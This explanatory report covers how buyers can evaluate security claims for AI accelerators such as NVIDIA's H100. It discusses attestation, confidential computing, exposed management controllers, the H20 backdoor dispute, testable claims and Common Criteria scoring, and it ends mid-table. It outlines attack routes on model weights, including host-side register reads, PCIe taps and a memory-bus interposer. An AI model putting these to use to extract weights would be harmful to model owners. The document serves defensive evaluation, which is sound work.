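# Independent evaluation of security claims for AI accelerators and compute infrastructure

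## AI computing hardware and why its security is hard for buyers to check

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator sits in a server beside an ordinary processor, the host, which runs the operating system, fetches data from storage and assigns work to the accelerator. A large server often has eight accelerators. A connection called PCIe joins the host to the accelerators, and faster links join the accelerators to one another. A small management computer on the motherboard lets staff control the machine remotely.

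The most valuable thing on an AI server is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Customers' prompts and documents pass through the same chips. Vendors therefore advertise security as well as speed. Some promise that weights and data are safe even from the company that operates the machine, but few buyers can check whether that is true.

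Four kinds of people might try to read or alter the weights. The first is another tenant, a customer who rents part of the same machine or uses the same accelerator later. The second is an administrator who runs the host machine for the cloud provider, or someone who has stolen that administrator's password. The third is someone with physical access, such as a technician or a burglar, who can open the case and attach equipment. The fourth is a supplier who designed, made or handled a chip, a board or a piece of software, and could have tampered with it before the owner's checks began.

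### How the server starts

A server runs firmware before it runs the operating system. Firmware is software that is stored permanently in a device and gives low-level control over its hardware. Almost all electronic devices contain some, according to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards agency. An AI server has firmware on the motherboard, in the management computer and inside every accelerator. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, contains at least three small processors with security duties. Whoever controls the firmware can undermine the software that runs on top of it, because the operating system depends on firmware to reach the hardware.

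Secure boot defends against altered firmware by having each component check the digital signature on the next piece of code and refuse to run it if the signature is wrong. The first component in this chain, called the root of trust, is not checked by anything else. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines such components as "inherently trusted", so they must be secure by design. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) places the company's root of trust on the GPU's own silicon. Secure boot stops an administrator from loading altered firmware onto the GPU, but it does not protect against mistakes in firmware that the vendor has signed.

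A remote customer cannot watch a server start, so they rely on attestation, in which the device signs a report of its identity and of the firmware and settings it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) describes the procedure on the H100. The factory burns a unique secret into each GPU, and the GPU uses a key derived from that secret to sign a report with 64 records, each containing a short digital fingerprint of some component. The customer's software traces the signature through a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. A full match means that the chip is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA released. Because every reference point in the comparison comes from NVIDIA, attestation can expose a counterfeit chip,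 or one that somebody loaded with the wrong firmware on its way to the data centre, but not a fault that NVIDIA built in.

The management computer is the baseboard management controller, or BMC. The US National Security Agency says it operates independently of the server's operating system and can act even when the server is off. A technician can use it to open a remote screen and keyboard, cut the power or replace firmware without walking to the rack. An intruder who gets into the BMC can do the same, which gives them the host administrator's powers and a few that otherwise require physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the effects of such a breach "can be catastrophic". They also write that NVIDIA's GPUs block the BMC from every path to a tenant's data and let it read only information about the card's health.

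Such intrusions don't require unusual skill. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet. About two thirds disclosed data derived from a password before login. The researchers recovered the passwords for two BMCs belonging to a US firm that rents out GPU servers.

### Where the weights go

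A careful owner encrypts model weights in storage, so a thief who copies the files can't use them without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design in which a key service holds that key and controls its release. An isolated program on the server sends the service an attestation report containing a fresh public key. The service checks the report and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that program can read it. This keeps storage staff from reading the weights, but it may not stop an intruder who has taken over the model owner's administrator account with the cloud provider. If the key service runs under that account, the intruder can obtain decryption with a simple edit to the service's policy.

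The host then decrypts the weights in its own memory, where they are very exposed on a conventional server. Cohere's *Security Model*, the AI company's account of its hosted service, says the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". Another tenant could too, by breaking out of the virtual machine (the simulated computer) it rents from the provider. Confidential computing is a hardware feature meant to prevent both. The processor isolates a program or a whole virtual machine from all other software on the computer, encrypts its memory with a temporary key that the operator cannot get, and supports attestation so that outsiders can check these protections. Intel and AMD build versions of it into their server processors, and NVIDIA's version for GPUs works only with one of theirs. The tenant still has to trust Intel or AMD as a supplier.

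The weights travel from the host to the GPU over PCIe. Engineers who debug new chips routinely attach a bus analyser between the host and a device to record all the traffic, and a thief with access to the rack could do the same. An administrator who controls the host's software can watch or alter the traffic without such equipment. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, a driver inside the protected virtual machine encrypts the weights again and places them in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies them from there, checks a code that would reveal any change, and decrypts them. Both ends also count the messages, so an old message sent again fails the check. Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt the connection itself if the host processor also supports this.

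An accelerator holds the model's weights in fast memory packaged with the processor. Gu and colleagues explain that when confidential mode is off, an administrator on the host can freely read and change this memory and the GPU's control registers through PCIe. Confidential mode adds a hardware firewall to block this access, and the GPU wipes the memory before another tenant can see it.

The GPU can compute only with unencrypted weights, and the H100 also keeps them unencrypted in memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which compares the performance and cost of such protections, reports that Blackwell encrypts this memory, but Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm only that the links between GPUs are encrypted. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to cut open the package and probe the wiring, with a high chance of ruining the chip.

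A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so its parts run on several, which exchange data over links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. Hopper servers in the eight-GPU mode do not encrypt this traffic, so someone who tapped the links could read it. Blackwell encrypts it. NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack for its 2026 Rubin platform. VentureBeat reports that one such rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, but both claims rely on NVIDIA's own account.

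Not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic has explored a design in which a small trusted program on a protected host decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this setup is not completely secure, because the data travels from the host to the accelerator unencrypted.

NVIDIA's own documents differ on how much of this protection holds against someone with physical access. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as a tap on PCIe, among the threats covered, and exclude only sophisticated ones. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for companies that deploy models in confidential virtual machines, lists all physical attacks as outside the design's protection, along with side channels, which are leaks through timing and other by-products of computation. A buyer worried about a dishonest technician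 could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which document they read.

### What stops buyers from finding out

Much of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, complain that NVIDIA has published overviews and some source code but no full specification, and that most of the relevant software is closed-source or sealed inside the GPU. They pieced the design together by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting messages between software and chip, and reading broadly written patents. They still could not determine which of the GPU's small processors carries out attestation, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. They think this does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But if specialists cannot establish that detail, an ordinary customer is unlikely to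 be able to judge the rest of the design.

Tests are also expensive. The same team used a server with two 84-core host processors and eight H100s, but could test only one GPU at a time because the machine did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes servers with vulnerable BMCs, some of which contain a million dollars of GPU hardware. Few buyers will drill into hardware that expensive to test it, and customers who rent by the hour cannot open the case.

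A buyer can run the machine and see that it works, but ordinary testing only establishes that expected inputs give the right outputs. Security depends on what happens when an adversary does something nobody planned for. Stealing a model's weights, for example, doesn't change its answers, so checking the answers wouldn't reveal the theft. NVIDIA also designed its confidential mode so that existing applications run unchanged, which is convenient but means that the customer sees almost nothing of it.

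*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) carefully measures throughput, delay and the loss of NVLink speed for seven production models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with Intel's and NVIDIA's protections switched on. Its authors state that they audited no security property and took the guarantee as given. Their figures show a buyer how much the protection slows the server, but not whether it is secure, because a flawed protection could slow the server just as much.

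### Who can do the checking

A vendor's own engineers are the best equipped to test its hardware. They have the source code, the designs and as many chips as they want to break, and they can fix the flaws they find. They can also test as an attacker would. NVIDIA, for example, has described how a team broke into a baseboard management controller (BMC) and used it to reach the host's operating system. But the vendor decides what to test and how much of the results to share with customers.

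A government or very large buyer may have the bargaining power to arrange a private audit that covers its own questions, either by reading source code under a confidentiality agreement or by sending in a firm of its choice. NVIDIA accepts that high-stakes deployments may call for source review or a third-party audit. The findings of a private audit normally stay between the buyer and the vendor, so smaller buyers learn nothing from them.

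An accredited independent laboratory tests a stated version of a product against requirements written in advance, in some cases as a protection profile shared by many vendors. The laboratory writes a report, and a certification body reviews it and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certification body oversees the laboratory but does not normally repeat the tests, so its decision is only as reliable as the evidence the laboratory gathered.

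Outsiders also do useful security checks that don't involve certification. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that outsiders struggle to verify what a cloud provider's staff can access, and cite Amazon's Nitro System as a case where a third party verified the limits on that access. Academic researchers choose their own targets and publish what they find.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed third-party auditing as an alternative to AI developers' assessments of themselves. It also noted that secure enclaves, the isolated areas on which confidential computing relies, existed only on general-purpose hardware and not on specialised AI chips. The H100, a leading accelerator, later supported confidential computing, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) reported that the security of such protections in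 practice was still unknown "due to a lack of independent testing". This was a concern because independent tests of the equivalent features on ordinary processors had found numerous potential vulnerabilities.

Researchers have since begun to run the missing tests. Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between a protected virtual machine and an H100, found that some leaked information to an attacker on the host, and reported the flaws to NVIDIA. They could not reach a conclusion about the route that serves CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs use to run on the GPU, because the code is closed.

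## Turning a vendor's assurance into a claim that can be tested

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company sells to Chinese customers. The regulator wanted NVIDIA to "explain the backdoor security risks associated with its H20 computing chips" (translation in TRT World, 2025) and provide supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. The regulator named no specific flaw. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) traces the summons to a US bill, the Chips Security Act, and the White House's AI Action Plan, both of which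 favoured checks on where advanced chips end up.

Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, made a broader claim in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*: "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch is a built-in control that lets someone remotely disable a chip without its owner's consent. Reber argued that such controls would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. That is a good reason for NVIDIA not to build a backdoor, but it isn't evidence about the H20's circuits. Reber also wrote that product security requires "independent validation", but he cited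 no independent examination of the chip.

By 12 August, despite his denial, Chinese authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Testing could not have proved Reber's statement either. Finding one working backdoor would disprove it, but a failed search might simply have missed one. Suppose that a chip shuts down when it receives one secret 128-bit message. A tester who tried a billion messages every second would need about 10^22 years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. The tester would also have to cover every chip NVIDIA sells and every version of its firmware, including future versions. Reading the design would rule out more than sending messages would, but the readers would need the complete design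 and evidence that the factory had followed it. Their answer would apply only to the chips and firmware they examined.

The terms are also loose. Reber exempts optional software features that the user controls, such as remote wipe on a phone. NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, and a customer who follows the company's attestation procedure would then refuse to give that GPU confidential work. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August 2025 release notes that users can also mark a GPU as ready by hand, so revocation need not stop the chip. Most engineers probably wouldn't call revocation a kill switch, but a suspicious regulator might, and Reber gave no definition precise enough to settle the disagreement.

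### What a testable claim has to state

In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues also urged AI developers to make verifiable claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. A verifiable claim is a falsifiable statement whose likelihood outsiders can judge from evidence and argument. They wanted such claims because outsiders could not hold developers to broad ethical principles.

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement that people can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence. It allows negative claims, for example that a program does not contain specific weaknesses. A vendor can therefore make a testable denial if it names what is absent and where.

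A testable claim about an accelerator has eight parts. The asset is the thing to be protected, such as a model's weights, and the property is what must stay true of it, such as that nobody else can read it. Both must be stated precisely. Gu and colleagues found that software on the host could read the headers of some commands sent to an H100, though not their encrypted contents. A promise that the host can read "no data" would therefore be false, even if the contents stayed secret.

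The claim must also describe the attacker's access and powers, and list the interfaces open to attack. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host with confidential mode on, 1,042 four-byte fields still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do. If a vendor leaves these registers off the list, a test of the claim can skip them.

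A testable claim also names the product, its firmware version and its configuration. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode, which change over time. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 with firmware version 96.00.61.00.01, but the August 2025 release requires at least version 96.00.D9.00 for the same mode. Until somebody repeats the experiments on newer firmware, their results, favourable and unfavourable, are established only for the older version.

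The assumptions are conditions the claim depends on but the test does not check, such as that the host processor's own protections work. The last part is the observation that would refute the claim. If the vendor and the tester don't agree on it beforehand, they can argue afterwards about whether a successful attack refuted the claim. Vendors who apply for a Common Criteria certificate put much of this in a document called a security target.

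Parts of the H20 denial would fit this form. For example, NVIDIA could claim that a batch of H20s with stated firmware, in servers cut off from the internet, will keep running a given program for 90 days. If the chips all stopped on the same day, the claim would fail. The trial would test for chips that need regular permission from their maker, but not for chips that wait for a secret command.

### A worked example: an H100 and a hostile host

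On its developer site, NVIDIA calls confidential computing "the best solution to protect AI models and data". A buyer could reasonably read this as "the GPU protects your model", a claim with no specified attacker, version or setting.

NVIDIA's declared threat model supplies much of what is missing. Nertney and Mandakolathur set three goals: to stop the host from reading a tenant's code and data, to stop it from altering them, and to stop devices attached to the PCIe and memory connections from leaking them. They count five kinds of threat as in scope:

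- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- software rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old version with known flaws
- attacks on the cryptography
- the replay of old data

The guarantees of confidential mode exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. A host operator can always cut the power or the network, so confidential mode could hardly guarantee protection against denial of service. A successful test of confidential mode therefore provides no evidence about kill switches.

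The table turns the slogan into a claim about a single H100. This claim is narrower than NVIDIA's threat model because it leaves out all physical attacks.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The weights of one model while it runs on the GPU |
| Property | The attacker cannot recover the weights |
| Attacker | Someone who controls all the host's software, including the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines, but cannot touch the hardware |
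| Interfaces | GPU registers and memory reachable over PCIe, the shared bounce buffer, and the baseboard management controller |
| Product and version | One H100, firmware 96.00.D9.00 (with the final digits of the tested card), driver 580.65.06, CUDA 13.0 |
| Configuration | Full confidential mode, with one GPU assigned to one protected virtual machine on an AMD host that has memory protection switched on |
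| Assumptions and exclusions | AMD's isolation works, NVIDIA's signed firmware is honest, and the tenant's own software does not leak the weights. Physical attacks and denial of service are excluded |
| Refuting observation | The attacker's program outputs a secret value that the testers hid among the weights |

Evaluators need to decide before the test begins whether side-channel attacks count against the claim. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe defences against them, such as switching off the counters that record the GPU's activity, while NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes such attacks entirely. The table does not exclude them, so a program that recovered the secret value by measuring delays would refute the claim.

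To run the test, one team generates a random 32-byte value inside the protected virtual machine and stores it among the weights. It checks the GPU's attestation report, loads the model and runs it. A second team, with full control of the host, runs an attack program that copies the bounce buffer, reads every register and memory address it can reach, and queries the management controller. The program then has to output the value. The odds of guessing it are 1 in 2^256, so a correct answer means the value leaked, and one leak is enough to refute the claim. The first team then resets the GPU and starts again with a new value.

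This method also works on the CUDA route, which carries the weights and which Gu and colleagues could not judge. Testers who search for a known value don't need the source code to recognise a leak. They could still miss one if the value came out in a compressed or weakly encrypted form that the program did not detect.

The testers should first run the same program with confidential mode off. The host can then read the GPU's memory freely, so the program should find the value almost every time. If it doesn't, it is broken, and its later failures to find the value are not evidence that confidential mode works. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were.

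The attestation check also matters because NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the activity counters back on. NVIDIA states in the release notes that a GPU in this mode fails attestation. Without the check, the testers could spend a week testing a configuration that the claim does not cover.

### What a pass means in numbers

Suppose the program fails in all n trials, and let p be its true chance of success in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. If p were any higher, the chance of at least one success would exceed 95%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, the bound is about 0.1%.

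Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators also rely on it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant suffered.

A 0.1% upper bound on an attack's success rate can still leave a system exposed, because attackers can try again. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, which take less than 17 hours at one a minute. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need 3 million consecutive failures, which would take nearly six years on one machine at the same speed.

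The formula is useful only when chance affects the result, as in an attack that depends on lucky timing. A driver that copies weights into the bounce buffer without encrypting them will probably do it every time, so testers would learn little more from 3,000 identical runs than from the first. They learn more if they vary the model, the amount of data and the errors they provoke, and the bound then applies to that mix of conditions. They also need to test several cards, because trials on one H100 can't reveal a manufacturing fault in another.

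The bound also applies only to the attack program that the testers wrote. Results from a drug trial can apply to later patients because the participants at least roughly resemble them, but a thief has no reason to repeat a method that failed 3,000 times and will look for one that the testers never tried.

### Whether narrow claims define the risk away

A vendor that writes its own claim can write one it is sure to pass. The claim in the table covers one GPU because in August 2025 NVIDIA's full confidential mode allowed only one per virtual machine. Companies that run large models need several, and NVIDIA offered them an eight-GPU mode on Hopper servers. That mode left the traffic between GPUs unencrypted and could not replace its encryption keys unless the user restarted the virtual machine. NVIDIA warns in the release notes that a sophisticated attacker with full access to the system could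 collect the encrypted traffic and try to break it. The claim in the table could therefore be true and still be of no use to a company with a model spread over eight H100s.

Cryptographers have met this problem before. *Status Report on the First Round*, on the US contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, describes a candidate, DFC, whose designers claimed "provable" security. Their proofs covered some kinds of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher using methods the model did not cover. The designers conceded that provable security was no panacea outside its domain but maintained that it added value.

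Narrow claims can be useful if users know what they don't cover. *The HACMS program*, which reviews a US research programme on mathematically verified software, warns that unreasonable assumptions can make such results useless, but it also describes the success of CompCert. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and its developers proved much of it correct. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were all in parts that the proof had assumed to be right, so users who had read the assumptions would have known which parts to doubt. He found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler he tested had bugs there.

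Published exclusions also let buyers compare products and notice when a vendor changes its claims. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) named both PCIe and NVLink as connections that a thief might tap and said the GPU encrypted everything that entered or left it, though it warned that early software might not support every claim. The 2025 edition mentions only PCIe in its passage on tapping and says elsewhere that NVLink traffic on Hopper is unencrypted. A buyer who compared the two editions would see that the claim for the same chip had narrowed.

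The same kind of comparison shows a mismatch between two NVIDIA documents from August 2025. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs serve one virtual machine over encrypted links. That month's release notes list only single-GPU support for Blackwell. A customer who asked which software version supported the eight-GPU mode would have learned that the current release did not.

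Broad assurances have exclusions too, but vendors put them where few buyers look. Reber's denial has no qualifications, yet under NVIDIA's contract terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, customers acknowledge that "no technology is absolutely secure", and the company's release notes include a notice that they are not a warranty. A vendor that openly lists its exclusions is at a disadvantage, because its product can look weaker than a rival's with no such list. Buyers can correct for this by treating anything a vendor leaves unstated as excluded.

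## How an evaluation under the Common Criteria works

The Common Criteria are the international standard for stating what a computing product protects and having an outside laboratory check that claim. Governments developed the standard, which ISO also publishes as ISO/IEC 15408. A companion volume on evaluation methodology sets out how laboratories should evaluate products.

A vendor might claim that a technician who opens the case of its AI server cannot read a model's weights from the host's memory. To get a certificate, the vendor has to turn this claim into formal requirements, give evidence for it to a laboratory, let the laboratory attack the server, and satisfy a national certification body.

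### Writing the requirements

Buyers with similar needs can start the process by writing a protection profile. It sets out the threats and requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall, without naming any brand. In the US, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversees evaluations. Its brochure *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) describes working groups in which agencies, vendors, laboratories and academics draft the profiles.

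The vendor then writes a security target for one specific product, and may claim that the target meets one or more profiles. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) requires the security target to define the physical and logical boundary of what the laboratory will evaluate. Everything outside that boundary is the environment, and the vendor must list its assumptions about the environment.

The evaluated part of a product can be small. Examples in the standard range from a whole office network to the cryptographic co-processor on a single chip. The server vendor could submit only the chip that encrypts memory, although the standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product. The vendor can also limit the evaluation to certain settings. A server's ordinary manual might describe dozens of configurations, while the manual for the evaluated version allows only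 one, so a customer who changes a setting may be running an unevaluated configuration.

This model suits a product that the customer buys and installs, but many companies rent accelerators from a cloud provider. The *Liaison Statement* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group that maintains the standard, lists cloud products and AI among the cases that might not fit the existing concept. In March 2026 the group extended its study of the problem by six months.

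A security target contains functional requirements and assurance requirements. Functional requirements state what the product must do, for example encrypt everything it writes to memory. Assurance requirements state what the evaluators must examine and how closely, for example whether they read the source code of the firmware that manages the encryption keys. The standard has a catalogue of each, so that vendors who make the same claim can use the same words.

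### Evidence, analysis and testing

The laboratory first checks that the security target is complete and consistent. It then asks the vendor for evidence, such as descriptions of the interfaces and design, manuals, test results and records of how the vendor controls versions and delivers the product. For demanding evaluations, the laboratory also needs the source code or the chip's design. Many of these evaluations also cover the sites where the vendor's engineers work. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) includes a sample checklist in which evaluators judge whether a fence is high enough, find an emergency exit that the vendor had not listed, and confirm that nobody can open it from outside.

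Next the evaluators run their own tests and, in all but the most basic evaluations, repeat a sample of the vendor's, to check that the security functions do what the documents describe. They also carry out a vulnerability analysis to find out whether an attacker could get round those functions. The standard defines five levels of this analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether the product has them. At AVA_VAN.2, they also analyze the vendor's documents themselves. At AVA_VAN.3, they concentrate on parts that concern them, such as an unusually complex interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they must follow a plan to search all the design evidence.

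The grade also affects what the evaluators have to read. At the two lowest grades, they need to know the bug lists and security bulletins for that type of product, but not specific conference papers or detailed university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they should also search academic research. A laboratory that evaluated an H100 at AVA_VAN.2 could therefore follow the methodology without reading the study in which Gu and colleagues found information leaking to the host.

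The methodology also describes two main ways to find a backdoor, such as the one China's regulator alleged in the H20. Evaluators may find a hidden interface by chance during other tests. They can also exercise every documented interface while a debugger records which code runs, and then read the code that never ran. The second method is much more systematic, but it requires the source code and would miss a backdoor hidden in code that the documented interfaces also run.

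Evaluators check that the product implements its encryption algorithms correctly, but they don't look for weaknesses in the algorithms themselves, which the methodology excludes from the vulnerability analysis.

### Oversight and publication

The laboratory sends its findings to the certification body in an evaluation technical report. The methodology lets each country decide how to check the laboratory's work. The certification body may, for example, ask the evaluators to present their findings or redo some of the work itself. If the laboratory finds a flaw, the certification body also decides whether the vendor can fix it and continue or must submit the product again.

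In the US, NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* requires every accredited laboratory to complete at least one commercial evaluation a year under NIAP's oversight. NIAP assigns points for problems it finds in the laboratory's work.

New flaws can appear while the certification body reviews the report. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report.

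If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and publishes a certification report alongside the security target. The laboratory's full technical report normally stays confidential. Vendors can remove sensitive details from the public copy of the security target, and Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists a guide to doing so. The security target is still the most useful document for a buyer, because it contains the boundary and the assumptions. The certificate for the imaginary server might give only its name, version and assurance level, and omit the vendor's assumption that every technician is honest.

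### The seven assurance levels

Most vendors pick one of seven ready-made packages of assurance requirements, called evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The table summarises the EAL definitions in Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022). The last column gives the strongest attacker that the product must resist, on a scale from Basic to High.

| Level | Main additions | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker |
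|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design information, the vendor's own test results, secure delivery | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | More complete tests, and controls on the place of development | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A modular design description, and source code or chip design | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
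| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | A design written in structured notation, with well-organised internals | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security rules, and a simpler, layered design | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A mathematical description of the high-level design, and a repeat of all the vendor's tests | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

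A higher level means evaluators examined the product's claims more closely, not that the product makes more claims. Suppose one accelerator has an EAL2 certificate that covers memory encryption, and another has an EAL5 certificate that covers only the signature check on its firmware. The second had a much more thorough evaluation, but its certificate is no evidence that model weights are safe in its memory. Common Criteria India, the Indian certification scheme, cautions that higher levels "do not necessarily imply 'better security'".

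The assurance level matters when two products make the same claims under the same assumptions, because the one evaluated at EAL5 must resist a stronger attacker than the one evaluated at EAL2.

Vendors can also strengthen a package by adding or upgrading individual components, but they must justify the change. For example, the vendor of an EAL4 product can replace AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5. In marketing, vendors often shorten the result to "EAL4+", which doesn't show which component changed, so buyers have to look it up in the security target.

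### Cost and time

The standard sets no prices or deadlines, but it describes how the burden of evaluation grows with the level. A laboratory should be able to complete an EAL1 evaluation at minimal cost and without the vendor's help. EAL2 should not require a substantial increase in the vendor's investment. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. At EAL5 and above, vendors probably have to design the product for the evaluation from the start.

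This is a serious limit for accelerators, because the leading products went on sale before anyone could ask for a certificate. If a vendor has such a chip evaluated at EAL4 with no added requirements, evaluators will test its resistance to attack only at level AVA_VAN.3.

Physical tests that ruin their samples would also cost a laboratory far more with accelerators than with smart cards. NIAP promises vendors faster, cheaper testing against a shared profile, but its brochure gives no figures for the time or money saved.

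### Exact conformance, the American approach

The US scheme, run by NIAP, has switched from the seven levels to a programme based on protection profiles, according to NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level*. If a product shows "exact conformance" to a profile that NIAP endorses, NIAP adds it to its Product Compliant List, from which US national security customers buy.

Exact conformance means that the evaluation covers exactly what the profile requires. A vendor may choose among options that the profile offers, but cannot drop a requirement, add one of its own, or raise the assurance level. Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited, introduced this rule on trial in 2017, and the 2022 edition made it part of the standard.

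The profile also specifies which tests evaluators run, so their results depend less on judgment and buyers can compare rival products directly. But vendors and buyers are bound by the profile's choices. If it leaves out physical attacks, the server vendor cannot have its protection against a dishonest technician evaluated under that profile, even if the protection is excellent. A product type with no endorsed profile normally cannot get onto the list.

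A vendor under either approach might try to keep an awkward feature out of the evaluation. NIAP tightened its rules against this in February 2025. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that the evaluation must now include a product's core functionality, which NIAP defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". A vendor whose product has wireless networking, for example, may have to explain why it left out the relevant requirements. It is unclear how much this rule would help with accelerators, because vendors sell them mainly to do arithmetic and could argue that confidential computing is not core functionality.

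NIAP also changed how it treats known flaws. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, a May 2025 policy requires evaluators to use prescribed search terms and keeps products with "crucial security-relevant vulnerabilities" off the list.

### How evaluators score an attack

Terms such as Basic and High come from a points system. Evaluators score each attack on five factors and add the scores to get a total called the attack potential. A higher total means a more difficult attack.

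Elapsed time covers everything from finding the weakness to completing the attack. Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how such products behave, while an expert also understands the underlying hardware and can devise new attacks. Knowledge of the product ranges from public documents to critical secrets that only a few of the vendor's employees know. Opportunity measures how long the attacker needs access and how many samples they use up. It is "easy" if the attack takes less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" if it takes less than a month and fewer than 100. Specialised equipment is something an attacker can buy or build without undue effort, while bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive.

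Suppose an attacker builds an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket, and uses it to record the traffic on the imaginary server's memory bus. The server encrypts that traffic, but the attacker has found a mistake in the encryption that lets them recover the weights. The table applies the points in the 2022 methodology to this attack.

| Factor | Points available | The attack on the memory bus | Score |
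|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 | Eleven weeks to find the mistake, build the board and use it | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | One expert in memory hardware | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Published specifications only | 0 |
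| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack impossible) | A few hours inside one server | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | A logic analyser, which records electrical signals, and the board | 4 |
| Total | | | 21 |

The next table converts a total into a rating and shows which grades of vulnerability analysis the product fails if the attack succeeds.

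| Total | Rating | Grades that the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
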